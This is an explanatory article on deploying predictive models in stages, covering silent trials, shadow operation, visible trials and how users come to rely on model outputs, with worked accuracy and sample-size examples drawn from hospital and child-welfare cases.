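# Introducing predictive models to their users: preproduction trials, override, rollback and the understanding of explanations

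## What it means to introduce a predictive model in stages

A predictive model is a program that turns data about a case into a score, class or forecast that someone uses to make a decision. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who are about to get worse, child-protection agencies to choose which reports to investigate, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and businesses to forecast sales. An organisation that introduces a model in stages first runs it on old cases, then runs it on live cases with the outputs hidden, and then lets staff see the outputs but not use them in decisions. After these three stages, which make up the preproduction period, the outputs may influence real decisions, at first on a small scale.

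### From data to decision

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a predictive tool became part of decisions at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report possible neglect or abuse, a call worker must decide whether to "screen in" the report, or send a social worker to investigate. The county holds hundreds of data elements on the people involved, far more than a worker can weigh during a call. Since August 2016, a tool has condensed them using two models. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the probability of a further report. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case.

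A threshold then turns the score into a recommendation. If any child's placement score reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The worker makes the decision after hearing the call, with the county's records also at hand. An investigation may follow, and its findings become part of the outcome that people can later judge the score against.

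The call worker is a human in the loop because the score affects the family only through her decisions. A supervisor who only monitors has a different role. If the software opened investigations by itself and a supervisor watched the list and could cancel them, cases would go ahead whenever the supervisor missed a mistake. A person who reads old files and marks which children came to harm, so that developers can train a model on them, shapes the model but decides no live cases. Work on training also uses the phrase "human in the loop", however, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a proposal to train an algorithm with humans in the loop so that it incorporates the way people decide.

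Job titles don't reliably show who is in the loop. At Duke University's hospitals, nurses "monitor" a tablet application called Sepsis Watch, which displays the output of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating health system innovation*, these nurses phone the emergency physicians about patients at high risk. They are in the loop because the model's output reaches the physicians through them.

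### The order of the stages

Names vary between fields, but the order is much the same.

| Stage | Cases | Do the people who decide see the output? | Can the output change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Past cases with known outcomes | No | No |
| Shadow operation | Live cases | No | No |
| Visible trial | Live or recent cases | Yes, beside their own judgement | No |
| Limited release | A small share of live cases, sites or users | Yes | Yes |
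| Full use | All cases the model is meant for | Yes | Yes |

In medicine, shadow operation is usually called a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists the terms "silent evaluation" and "shadow evaluation". Software engineers call a limited release a canary release.

In *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) argued that hospitals had a stepwise procedure for new drugs but nothing equivalent for AI, and they built a framework named SALIENT to fill the gap. It starts by defining the problem, then proceeds through a retrospective study, a silent trial and a pilot to a large trial or general roll-out. Between the silent trial, when outputs are hidden, and the pilot in clinical practice, SALIENT has no separate stage in which users see outputs that are not yet used in care.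 Duke has a modest version of that stage. Around the silent period, a few selected clinical leaders, who are not the ordinary users, look at delayed results and check whether the proposed thresholds make sense to them.

Outside medicine, the steps tend to be coarser. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) draw on workshops and interviews with companies and Swedish public agencies to describe three steps, which are proof of concept, first usable product and rollout. Teams set a threshold for each step before they start it. Jönsson and colleagues treat these thresholds as provisional, because an organisation can confirm a model's value only once it is used in real work.

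Not every research group follows the whole sequence. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 groups that had trialled or implemented models for patients getting worse in hospital. Of these, 71% reported a silent or other prospective evaluation, and half reported a small clinical trial.

Introducing a model in stages tests whether it works at a particular site and whether its users know when to rely on it. The groups in the review found that hospitals differed in their criteria for intensive care and their rates of deterioration, and that some staff entered vital signs late, which delayed the predictions. Offline tests and shadow operation address problems of this kind, but evidence about users can be gathered only once they see the model's output. In SALIENT, the silent trial connects the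 model to live data, and the pilot adds the screen and the clinical workflow. The review *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on women's reproductive health, likewise assigns data availability, timing and alert volume to the silent phase, and clinicians' comprehension and their reasons for overriding to the pilot that follows.

### Measuring the model: an example ward

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 ward patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate (die on the ward or need a transfer to intensive care). The model gives each patient a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

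| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Patient does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the model raises an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it raises no alert, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A nurse who receives alerts during a shift wants to know how many of them are real. The positive predictive value gives that share, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half the alerts are false because so many patients stay well that an error rate of 10% among them produces 90 false alerts.

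The positive predictive value therefore depends on how common deterioration is on the ward as well as the model. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, and the value would drop to 30%.

All three measures change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, summarises the score's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ward has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs of patients. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them (72%), only the deteriorating patient is above the threshold, and in 20 × 90 = 1,800 (2%), only the other patient is. In the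 remaining 26%, both patients fall on the same side, and the alert table does not show which has the higher score. The AUROC could therefore lie anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. Neither the AUROC nor the model's performance at the threshold staff will use determines the other.

The figures assumed for the example ward are optimistic. In the review by van der Vegt and colleagues, nearly all groups set their threshold according to how many alerts staff could handle. The resulting sensitivities ranged from 25% to 63%, and the positive predictive values from 10% to 40%.

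*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in one American health system, where 4.6% of patients deteriorated. The best score, a machine-learning model named eCART, would have raised an alert in 73,761 stays at its moderate threshold and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 deteriorations. Its sensitivity of 84% was above the example ward's, but only about 19% of the patients with an alert deteriorated. A stricter threshold raised that share to 27% but missed 1,278 more deteriorations. The paper's authors include staff of AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so independent comparisons would be useful, although the low share of true alerts is not a favourable result for the product.

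The same data show why a hospital should not rely on performance figures from elsewhere. The Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available commercial score, had an AUROC of 0.856 at one of the system's seven hospital campuses and 0.727 at another.

A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee a tolerable workload. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, including AgileMD staff, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.834 on past admissions and 0.828 on live ones, so the model ranked patients about equally well on both. In the past data, however, only 9% of the scores above the moderate threshold were followed by deterioration within 24 hours. This figure counts every new score separately, whereas the example ward counts each patient once, so it is closer to what someone who sees the score refresh all day would experience.

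### What good numbers leave open

Suppose the example ward runs its model in shadow mode for a year and its performance figures hold up. The hospital still doesn't know how nurses respond to the model's alerts, because no nurse has seen one, and a second year in shadow mode wouldn't change that. Researchers have not filled this gap in other ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. The papers overwhelmingly reported AUROC, predictive values and similar technical measures, and much less about how people interact with the tools.

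Showing a model's outputs to clinicians may not improve patients' outcomes. One group in the review by van der Vegt and colleagues had a model with an AUROC of about 0.9 on past data and 0.73 on simulated live data. When the group sent the model's alerts to the charge nurse, who runs the ward, patients' outcomes did not change. The group then sent the alerts to the nurse of the rapid response team, which treats patients in sudden decline. In that trial, care processes improved and hospital deaths fell, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The two trials also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much the change of nurse mattered. Several groups reported that when outcomes do not improve, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a poor model or a poor response to a good one.

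At Duke, intensive care unit leaders asked for a tool to identify low-risk heart-attack patients, who could safely go elsewhere. Emergency physicians overwhelmingly ignored it. They told the developers they did not need a "tool to tell them how to do their job", and they had to type the data in by hand for a benefit that went mainly to another department. Sandhu and colleagues attribute the failure to this mismatch, which measuring the model's AUROC would not have revealed.

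### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

Users can make two opposite mistakes, and one alert from the example ward illustrates both. The model flags a man in bed 12 because his chart records a high breathing rate of 28 a minute.

Suppose first that someone mistyped 18. The man is sitting up and chatting. If the nurse sees this but still calls the rapid response team because the score is high, she shows automation bias, which means following a model's output despite available information that it is wrong. Specialists call this an error of commission. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the model did not flag it. The ward has 20 patients who deteriorate without an alert, and a nurse who skips their beds because there was no alert makes this second kind of error.

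Now suppose the 28 is correct and the man is becoming confused. The nurse has answered four false alarms since breakfast and dismisses this one unread. This is algorithm aversion, rejecting a model after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person. She loses a good deal of information by dismissing the alert, even though she is right that most alerts are false. An alert raises the estimated chance that a patient will deteriorate from 10% to 47%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 2%.

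Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. For the man in bed 12, this would mean counting his breaths, then standing down in the first case and calling the team in the second.

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits and in diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where nobody can. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task and the degree of automation help predict which of the two will dominate. A ward alert has features of both kinds of task, because it is a forecast based on signs a nurse can check now. Since some forecasts fail through bad luck, it usually takes many cases to judge whether reliance was appropriate.

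A hospital also cannot tell from how often staff follow the model whether they rely on it appropriately. Two nurses could agree with the model equally often, each acting on 85 of the 170 alerts. One might pick alerts at random and reach about 40 of the 80 patients in real trouble, while the other examines each patient first and reaches all 80, with five false alarms.

Allegheny County supplied a rare real-world test of the difference between a model's quality and the quality of its use. For a time a fault fed wrong inputs to the tool, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores. Workers screened in 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were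 much less discerning about scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. So the workers partly made up for a faulty tool, which suggests that a model's quality doesn't determine how well people use it. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived and could still look up the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who learn the job with the tool already in place would catch as many errors.

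## Testing on past data and in shadow operation

An offline test is quick because the outcomes are already recorded, but its result applies to live use only if the model will receive the same information, in the same form, about the same sort of people. Any of these conditions can fail without the test showing it.

### What past data can hide

Allegheny County, which runs the child-welfare tool, later worked with researchers on a model that predicts which tenants facing eviction will need homelessness services within a year. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) report in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* that, early in that work, one of the strong predictors of homelessness was whether the county had a recorded age for a person or had estimated it. The county's database overwrote the old entry whenever a programme recorded someone's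 age, so a person who turned to a county service in March would have a recorded age even in data meant to show what the county knew in January. The model was using evidence of the later contact with services, which would not exist yet when it had to make a real prediction.

Specialists call this data leakage. Teams usually guard against it with temporal validation, training the model on data up to, say, January 2019 and testing it on what happened in the following twelve months. This works only if the team knows when each piece of information became available, and a field that staff overwrite doesn't record that. Vajiac and colleagues had to ask, for each column, when the county would have known the values.

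The choice of test cases can also leak information. Suppose the developers of a ward model leave out patients who went home within a day, because their records contain little data. Nobody knows at admission which patients will leave that soon, so the live model will have to score them even though it was never tested on such patients.

A change in the data feed causes a different problem. Hospitals usually train models on a data warehouse, a cleaned copy of the medical record that is several processing steps away from the live database, so someone has to match each item in the warehouse to its live counterpart. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that makes this connection at Stanford's hospitals and reports tests of it with 12 models. Each model predicts whether a component of a blood test will come back abnormal, so that doctors could skip tests with a predictable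 result. The offline test used orders from 2015 to 2021, and the live test ran silently for five weeks in early 2023.

All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data. The loss ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged about 0.05. Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, but a fall in every model is hard to explain by chance. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the losses may have come from items that were in the warehouse but missing from the live record when the model ran, imperfect matching between the two databases, or drift. They did not separate the effects of these causes, but they found that the models did better on patients with more available data.

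The patients had changed as well. The average age of those who had a magnesium test rose from 53 to 62, and the share of sodium results outside the normal range rose from 12% to 17%. A hospital can reduce this problem by testing on its most recent cases, but even those predate the model's use.

### Running a model with its outputs hidden

In shadow operation, the model predicts from the data available in the live systems at that moment, before anyone knows the outcome. Future information therefore cannot leak into its predictions, and missing or late data lowers its measured performance just as it would in real use.

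The first decision is what triggers the model. At Stanford, a doctor's signature on a test order triggered the prediction. A model for detecting when ward patients are getting worse would more likely run on a timer, perhaps every 15 minutes, for everyone on the ward. The trigger also determines which patients the model scores, and these patients have to match the group on which the developers tested it.

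The software then collects the inputs, computes the score and stores both with the patient's identifier and the time. Without the stored inputs, the team could not tell why the model produced a strange score if the record had since changed, as the age field in Allegheny County did. The inputs also let the team check the data feed for errors like the one in the county's child-welfare tool, which people found only after launch.

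During shadow operation, the people who decide about the patient's care must not see the model's score. If a nurse saw an alert and called for help, the patient might recover because of it, and the alert would then be counted as a false alarm. Blinding keeps the model from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. The simplest way to do this is to have people who aren't treating the patients run the trial, so that no clinician has to ignore a score on the screen.

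Once the outcome is available, the team matches it to the stored prediction. The wait is short for a blood test, at least 30 days for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge, and a year for the homelessness model. For each model, Stanford's software runs a scheduled program that looks up outcomes as they become available. Someone also has to decide what counts as the true outcome. An administrative code may be easy to collect, but a clinician's review of the case may be more accurate.

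Before the first live case, the team should write down the criteria the model must meet to move to the next stage. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a model will find it easy to call a disappointing result good enough. For the example ward, the hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 75%, no more than 20 alerts per 100 patients, and a score for at least 95% of the patients on the ward. The criteria have to cover false alarms as well as missed cases, since a model that raises an alert for every patient has perfect sensitivity.

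### The kidney-ultrasound model

That happened to a model developed in Toronto. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. In many it resolves by itself, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors follow these children with an ultrasound every three to six months, often for years, and some also undergo a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the model, which estimates the probability of obstruction from two ultrasound images. If it worked, some children could avoid the invasive tests and others could have surgery sooner.

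The developers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and kept a random fifth for testing. The clinicians wanted a sensitivity of 90% because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful, so the team set the threshold to meet that target. The model did well offline. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients. The clinical team treated these patients as usual and had no access to the predictions.

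| Test of the version that uses images alone | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scans, random fifth | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original processing | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images converted to JPEG | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although only 136 were. The AUROC was 0.50, with a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave nearly every kidney the same score. Sensitivity rose from 92% to 100%, so anyone who looked only at that measure would have thought the model had improved.

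The team first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause. The new children were younger, on average 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The team therefore built a version of the model that also used the child's age and the side of the kidney. Its AUROC was 0.51. Setting all ages to zero raised this to 0.57, and setting the side to zero gave 0.54, but the model still classified nearly every kidney as obstructed.

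The main cause was the file format, as the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the same cropping and normalisation did not help. When the team saved them as JPEG files and read them in again, the AUROC rose to 0.84 for the version that used images alone and 0.85 for the version with age and side. The random fifth could not have exposed this problem, because its images all came from the same JPEG collection as the training images.

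The model recovered less fully than the AUROC suggests. After the conversion, it still raised a false alarm for roughly 70% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% offline. Its sensitivity was well above the 90% that the clinicians had asked for, so the threshold was now lower than they had intended.

The first silent trial was also no longer an independent test, because the team had used its scans to find the fault and choose the repair, so the repair would look good on them. Kwong and colleagues therefore added these scans to the training data, retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. The AUROC was 0.92 for images alone and 0.91 with age and side. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the repair worked, and it also showed that adding age and side was unnecessary. The specificity, at just over 50%, remained below the offline figure.

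The faulty version never put patients at risk. If the hospital had gone straight from the offline test to the clinic, doctors would have received a warning for every child they saw and would probably have noticed within days. A fault that affected only one ultrasound machine, or one child in ten, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What silent trials usually measure

Besides accuracy, Kwong and colleagues used the trial period to study the software's speed and families' attitudes, neither of which requires anyone to see a prediction. People without training could get a result from the software in under a minute. Of the 44 who answered a questionnaire sent to families, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. The rest worried that it would replace their conversations with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

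Few teams do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, February 2026) found that the studies neglected users and reported relatively little about involving the people whom a model would affect. Far more studies reported technical measures than reported checking the model's outputs against a clinical ground truth at the site, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Without a thorough check, a high AUROC may mean only that the model's outputs match a convenient label. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, adds in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical use.

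Silent trials have no formal guidelines, but an international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), intends to write some. The group argues, according to McCradden and colleagues, that hospitals lack evidence of how a model performs on their own patients and systems. A silent trial can supply that evidence before the model affects anyone's care. It also lets a hospital choose its own thresholds, test the security of the data connection, check whether the model works equally well for different groups of local patients, and involve patients in the planning. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

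The Toronto and Stanford results support local testing, since a hospital cannot learn about its own file formats or database mappings from another hospital's paper. Whether the trials should be mandatory is a harder question. Cloud computing for Stanford's silent test cost less than $300, but Corbin and colleagues say that running such a system also takes engineers, data scientists, and specialists in medical records and network security. A small hospital may have none of these staff and may treat too few patients to get a useful answer.

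A silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, found a model to be less accurate than it had been on past data. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) describe the model, which they built, in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. It uses a child's first day of data to predict whether the stay will be short (one to three days) or longer. It was right in 88% of past cases. The hospital then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, and it was right in 78%.

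Rigny and colleagues describe the silent results as consistent with the test set. That seems generous, because the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 22%, and the samples are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The result may still be good enough for planning beds. The researchers' models outperformed a panel of six clinicians, but that comparison used only 50 test patients. It took place outside the silent trial, so it does not show that the models would have beaten clinicians on the live admissions.

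There is even less evidence from the stage after silent trials. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for empirical studies of medical models after development and included only 18, one group of which was silent evaluations. Few studies monitored a model in live use, and those were mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

### How long a shadow period needs to be

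The length of a shadow period depends mainly on how many bad outcomes the team needs to observe. Suppose the hospital with the example ward expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Sensitivity is a proportion, so the standard formula for the sample size applies:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected proportion, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.80 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246.

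All 246 must be patients who deteriorate, because sensitivity is measured only on them. If 10% of patients on the ward deteriorate, the hospital needs 2,460 patients in total. At the 4.6% rate in the health system that Edelson and colleagues studied, it would need about 5,350. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 percentage points would quadruple either total.

Specificity is much easier to measure, because 2,214 of the same 2,460 patients stay well. With a specificity of 90%, the margin of error would be just over 1 percentage point. A team can therefore estimate the model's false alarm rate precisely long before it knows how many deteriorating patients the model misses.

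Testing whether the model works for a minority of patients takes much more data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a ward's patients and deteriorates as often as everyone else. To estimate the model's sensitivity for this group to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 246 deteriorating patients from the group, which means 2,460 group members and 49,200 ward patients overall. If the ward treats 1,000 patients a year, this takes 49 years, compared with about two and a half years for an equally precise estimate for all patients. A hospital with twelve such wards would need about four years for the group estimate and two and a half months for the overall one.

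If the hospital stopped after 2,460 patients, it would have seen about 12 deteriorating patients from the small group. The margin of error would be around 22 points, so the hospital would learn very little from an observed sensitivity of 80%. The Toronto trial's check for bias also relied on a small sample. It reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the second silent trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model got all six right, which by the exact method for small samples is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

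The formula also assumes that cases are independent. The 75 obstructed scans in the second silent trial came from 28 children, and two scans of the same kidney provide less information than scans of two different children. Counting every score in a patient's stay as a separate case would be the equivalent mistake on a ward.

A hospital that cannot wait for 49,200 patients can pool results with other hospitals that use the same model, although this brings back the differences between sites that the local trial was meant to detect. It can also accept a wider margin for small groups and state this in its criteria. Or it can end the shadow period when the overall figures are good enough and keep measuring the small groups during live use, although by then the alerts will have begun to affect the outcomes. The time of year matters too, because a trial that ends in August has not covered a winter,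 however many patients it included.

### When care changes the outcome

Blinding removes the model's influence on the outcome, but patients still receive ordinary care. A nurse who notices that a patient is breathing too fast may treat him in time without any alert. If he then stays well, the model's hidden warning counts as a false alarm even though it was justified. This will happen more often where existing care is better.

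Allegheny County gives rental assistance to tenants who face eviction and apply for help, largely on a first-come, first-served basis. A homelessness model tested there in shadow operation ranks all tenants with a recent eviction case, whether or not they have asked for help. It lists the 100 at highest risk, since the county can help about 100 people a month. For the shadow test, Vajiac and colleagues drew up such a list as of September 2022 and left the county's process unchanged. Within a year, 22 of the 100 people had used homelessness services, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction.

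Twelve people on the list received rental assistance through the ordinary process, and four of them used homelessness services anyway. Nobody can tell whether the other eight would have become homeless without the money. The number of people who would have become homeless without help therefore ranges from 22 of the 100, if the money made no difference to those eight, to 30, if it made the difference for all of them. Vajiac and colleagues treat 22% as a lower bound, assuming that the assistance works.

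*Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) supports that assumption. It reports a randomised trial that offered people at imminent risk temporary financial help, averaging nearly $2,000. The offer reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%, almost eliminating it. If help were that effective for people on the Allegheny list, and the county gave it to everyone listed, nearly every prediction would look wrong. Corbin and colleagues call such models "victims of their own success". The distortion is limited during a shadow period, because only a few people receive the relevant help, but it can become severe once staff act on the predictions.

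The test was also small. With 100 people on the list, the margin of error around 22% is about 8 points either way. On past data, a simple rule that listed the people who had been homeless most recently found an average of 15 in 100. The shadow test shows that the model is far better than a random choice, but not that it is better than this rule.

The test also does not show who would benefit from help. A risk model identifies people likely to become homeless, some of whom may need more than money. In *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, an undated article from Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government, county officials say that families with children can often avoid homelessness with financial aid, whereas the people at highest risk often need other support. Phillips and Sullivan found larger effects among people with a history of homelessness and among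 those without children. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and even a highly accurate list of people at risk cannot resolve the disagreement.

Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial that would draw up one list of candidates by the current process and another with the model, then randomly assign people on each list to receive assistance or not. Comparing the people without assistance on the two lists would show which list was better at finding those who become homeless. Comparing people with and without assistance would show how much the money helps. Such a trial would deny money to some people who qualify for it, so the researchers also considered using the days when funds happened to run out as a natural comparison. No results from the trial seem to have been published. The Harvard article describes a later pilot in which, according to the county's chief analytics officer,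 many of those who received help were still housed. Without a comparison group, this does not show that the model or the money kept them housed.

The label may also depend on someone's judgement. In the Toronto study, "obstructed" meant that the child eventually had surgery. Surgeons differ in when they operate, and parents in what they agree to, so a model can score well by predicting what surgeons do, including their mistakes. The homelessness label also misses people who sleep in a car or on a friend's sofa and never contact a service. A shadow trial measures agreement with the label, so the team has to argue separately that the label is close to the outcome the team cares about.

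### When a hidden output warns of serious harm

The Allegheny list included 17 people who did not ask for assistance, received none and became homeless within the year. Vajiac and colleagues count them as people the model could have helped the county to reach. Such cases also raise the uncomfortable question of whether an organisation running a model in shadow operation should hold a warning about a particular person, say nothing so as not to disturb the test, and then record that the warning came true.

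The main argument for not acting on a model's warnings during a silent trial is that nobody yet knows whether they are reliable. The Toronto model warned about every child during its first silent trial, and acting on those warnings could have sent about a hundred children without an obstruction for needless tests. That model had done well on past data, so the homelessness model's good results on past data did not establish that its warnings would be reliable. Acting on the outputs would also unblind the trial and delay evidence that could help later patients. People in the trial receive the care they would have received without the model, which is why Kwong and colleagues describe a silent trial as a minimal-risk environment.

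This argument weakens as evidence accumulates. After 2,000 patients, the hospital may have good reason to believe that nearly half of the hidden alerts are real. The consequences of responding also matter. Walking over to a patient's bed takes a few minutes and does little harm if the alert is false, but rental assistance comes from a limited budget, so giving it to someone on the list means another tenant goes without.

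Kwong and colleagues list questions for planning a silent trial. The questions cover drift, bias, feasibility and the attitudes of patients and staff, but not what to do about a warning that is hidden from clinicians. There are no formal guidelines on this either, so each team has to decide for itself, and it should do so before the trial starts, when no particular patient is involved.

For the example ward, a defensible rule would let a clinician outside the treating team review the hidden alerts with the highest scores. If the chart shows a danger that the ward seems to have missed, such as a breathing rate of 28 in a patient who is newly confused, the clinician phones the ward and reports these signs without mentioning the score. Any competent colleague who saw that chart would make the same call, so the duty to act comes from the facts in the chart and doesn't depend on trust in the model.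 The team marks the patient as unblinded and reports its results both with and without such cases. This adds some work and makes the trial slightly less clean.

The homelessness model leaves less room for this, because no bedside check could confirm a forecast about the next twelve months. The better protection here is to limit the trial itself. The team can decide in advance how much evidence would justify ending the silent period early, much as committees that monitor drug trials may stop a trial when one treatment is clearly better. It can also delay releasing the outputs, so that no employee has to withhold a warning while there is still time to act on it. The organisation has still chosen not to look at the outputs sooner, though, and it should be able to defend that choice to the people on the list.

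### What blinded users cannot learn

The people who will use the model gain no experience of it during a shadow period. After 2,460 patients, the developers of the ward model may know that it misses one deteriorating patient in five, and perhaps that it does worse when vital signs arrive late. The nurses know none of this, and they have never compared a score with their own impression of a patient or had a chance to notice which alerts tend to be false.

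A hospital can present the figures in a training session and draw plenty of examples from the logged cases, but knowing that 47% of alerts are real doesn't tell a nurse whether the one in front of her is. Even with a year of evidence on the model, staff would be working with its predictions for the first time on the first day of live use, and their first mistakes with it would affect real patients.

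## Trials in which users see predictions that do not yet count

In a visible trial, unlike in shadow operation, the people who will use a model see its outputs so that they can compare them with their own judgement. The outputs are not yet allowed to influence decisions, so users can learn when the model is reliable before they have to depend on it.

### Replay, deciding first and live display

The safest way to run a visible trial is to replay past cases. A nurse opens a former patient's record as it stood at a certain hour, decides whether she would call the rapid response team, looks at the model's score and then learns what happened. At two minutes per case, she can review 30 alerts in an hour. If the example ward treats 1,000 patients a year, the model raises 170 live alerts, or about three a week. A nurse who works a quarter of the hours is on duty for fewer than one a week, so she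 would need more than eight months to see 30.

Replay can't affect the care of the patients in it, but it shows users only what was recorded. A nurse can't see, for example, that a patient is sitting up and chatting. The trial team also has to hide anything added to the record after the model produced its score. If the nurse can read a note that a colleague wrote an hour later, her judgment will look better than it would have been at the time, just as a model's performance does when later information leaks into its test data.

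Alternatively, users can decide live cases first and see the prediction afterwards. The nurse examines her patient, records whether she expects him to get worse and only then sees the score. She learns most from the cases where she and the model disagree, and the hospital gets a record of what its staff decide without the model. Feedback has to wait for the outcome, which takes about a day for a patient getting worse and a year for homelessness.

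People who record a judgement before seeing a prediction can still change it afterwards. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), online participants ran a simulated bread shop. Each day they chose how many loaves to order, saw an AI's recommendation and then kept their own number or took the AI's. Over 30 rounds, the 516 people who received recommendations took them 43% of the time. The experiment allowed them to switch, and always taking the recommendation would have earned them about 10% more. A hospital that wants the scores to have no effect should show them only after staff have acted, as Duke does when its clinical leaders look at delayed results.

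In the most realistic form of trial, a live display, the scores appear on the screen as they would in full use, but staff have instructions to keep working by the existing rules. Users find out how often the alerts interrupt them and whether the alerts come before or after they notice the problem themselves. Feedback is slow and patchy, because a busy nurse may never hear what happened to a patient she handed over.

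A live display is also the most likely to influence care. A nurse who sees a high score will probably check on the patient sooner, and the hospital should not discourage her. Her visit may change the outcome, so the hospital should finish measuring the model's accuracy in shadow operation before it turns the display on.

Users who compare the outputs with what they know can find gaps that an accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Brown's article for the MIT Sloan business school, *For successful machine learning tools, talk with end users*, describes how a hospital network in New York State introduced a tool for predicting readmission. Care managers noticed that it did not flag some patients they considered high-risk. The managers knew that a patient lived alone or had no car, but this information was in free-text notes that the developers could not add to the model. The developers built a dashboard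 that showed this information beside the score. A replay of old cases could have revealed the gap before the tool reached the wards.

Developers who cannot yet reach the eventual users sometimes test a prototype with other people. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for giving a prototype to paid online workers over several sessions, one of which can have the AI switched off as a baseline. The paper argues that offline tests miss how people adapt, because a user sees only a small sample of the outputs and may give up after a few failures. Online workers can show that a screen is confusing, but they lack a nurse's knowledge of patients.

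### How a mental model forms

Users in any of these trials build a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the predictive model does and where it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on beliefs about failure and defines the predictive model's error boundary as a function f that is true for the cases the model gets right and false for those it gets wrong. The user's mental model is a guess at f based only on the features the user can see, which may differ from those the predictive model uses. When the guess is wrong, the user either follows a mistaken output or rejects a correct one.

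To study how people learn the boundary, Bansal and colleagues had online workers look for defective objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

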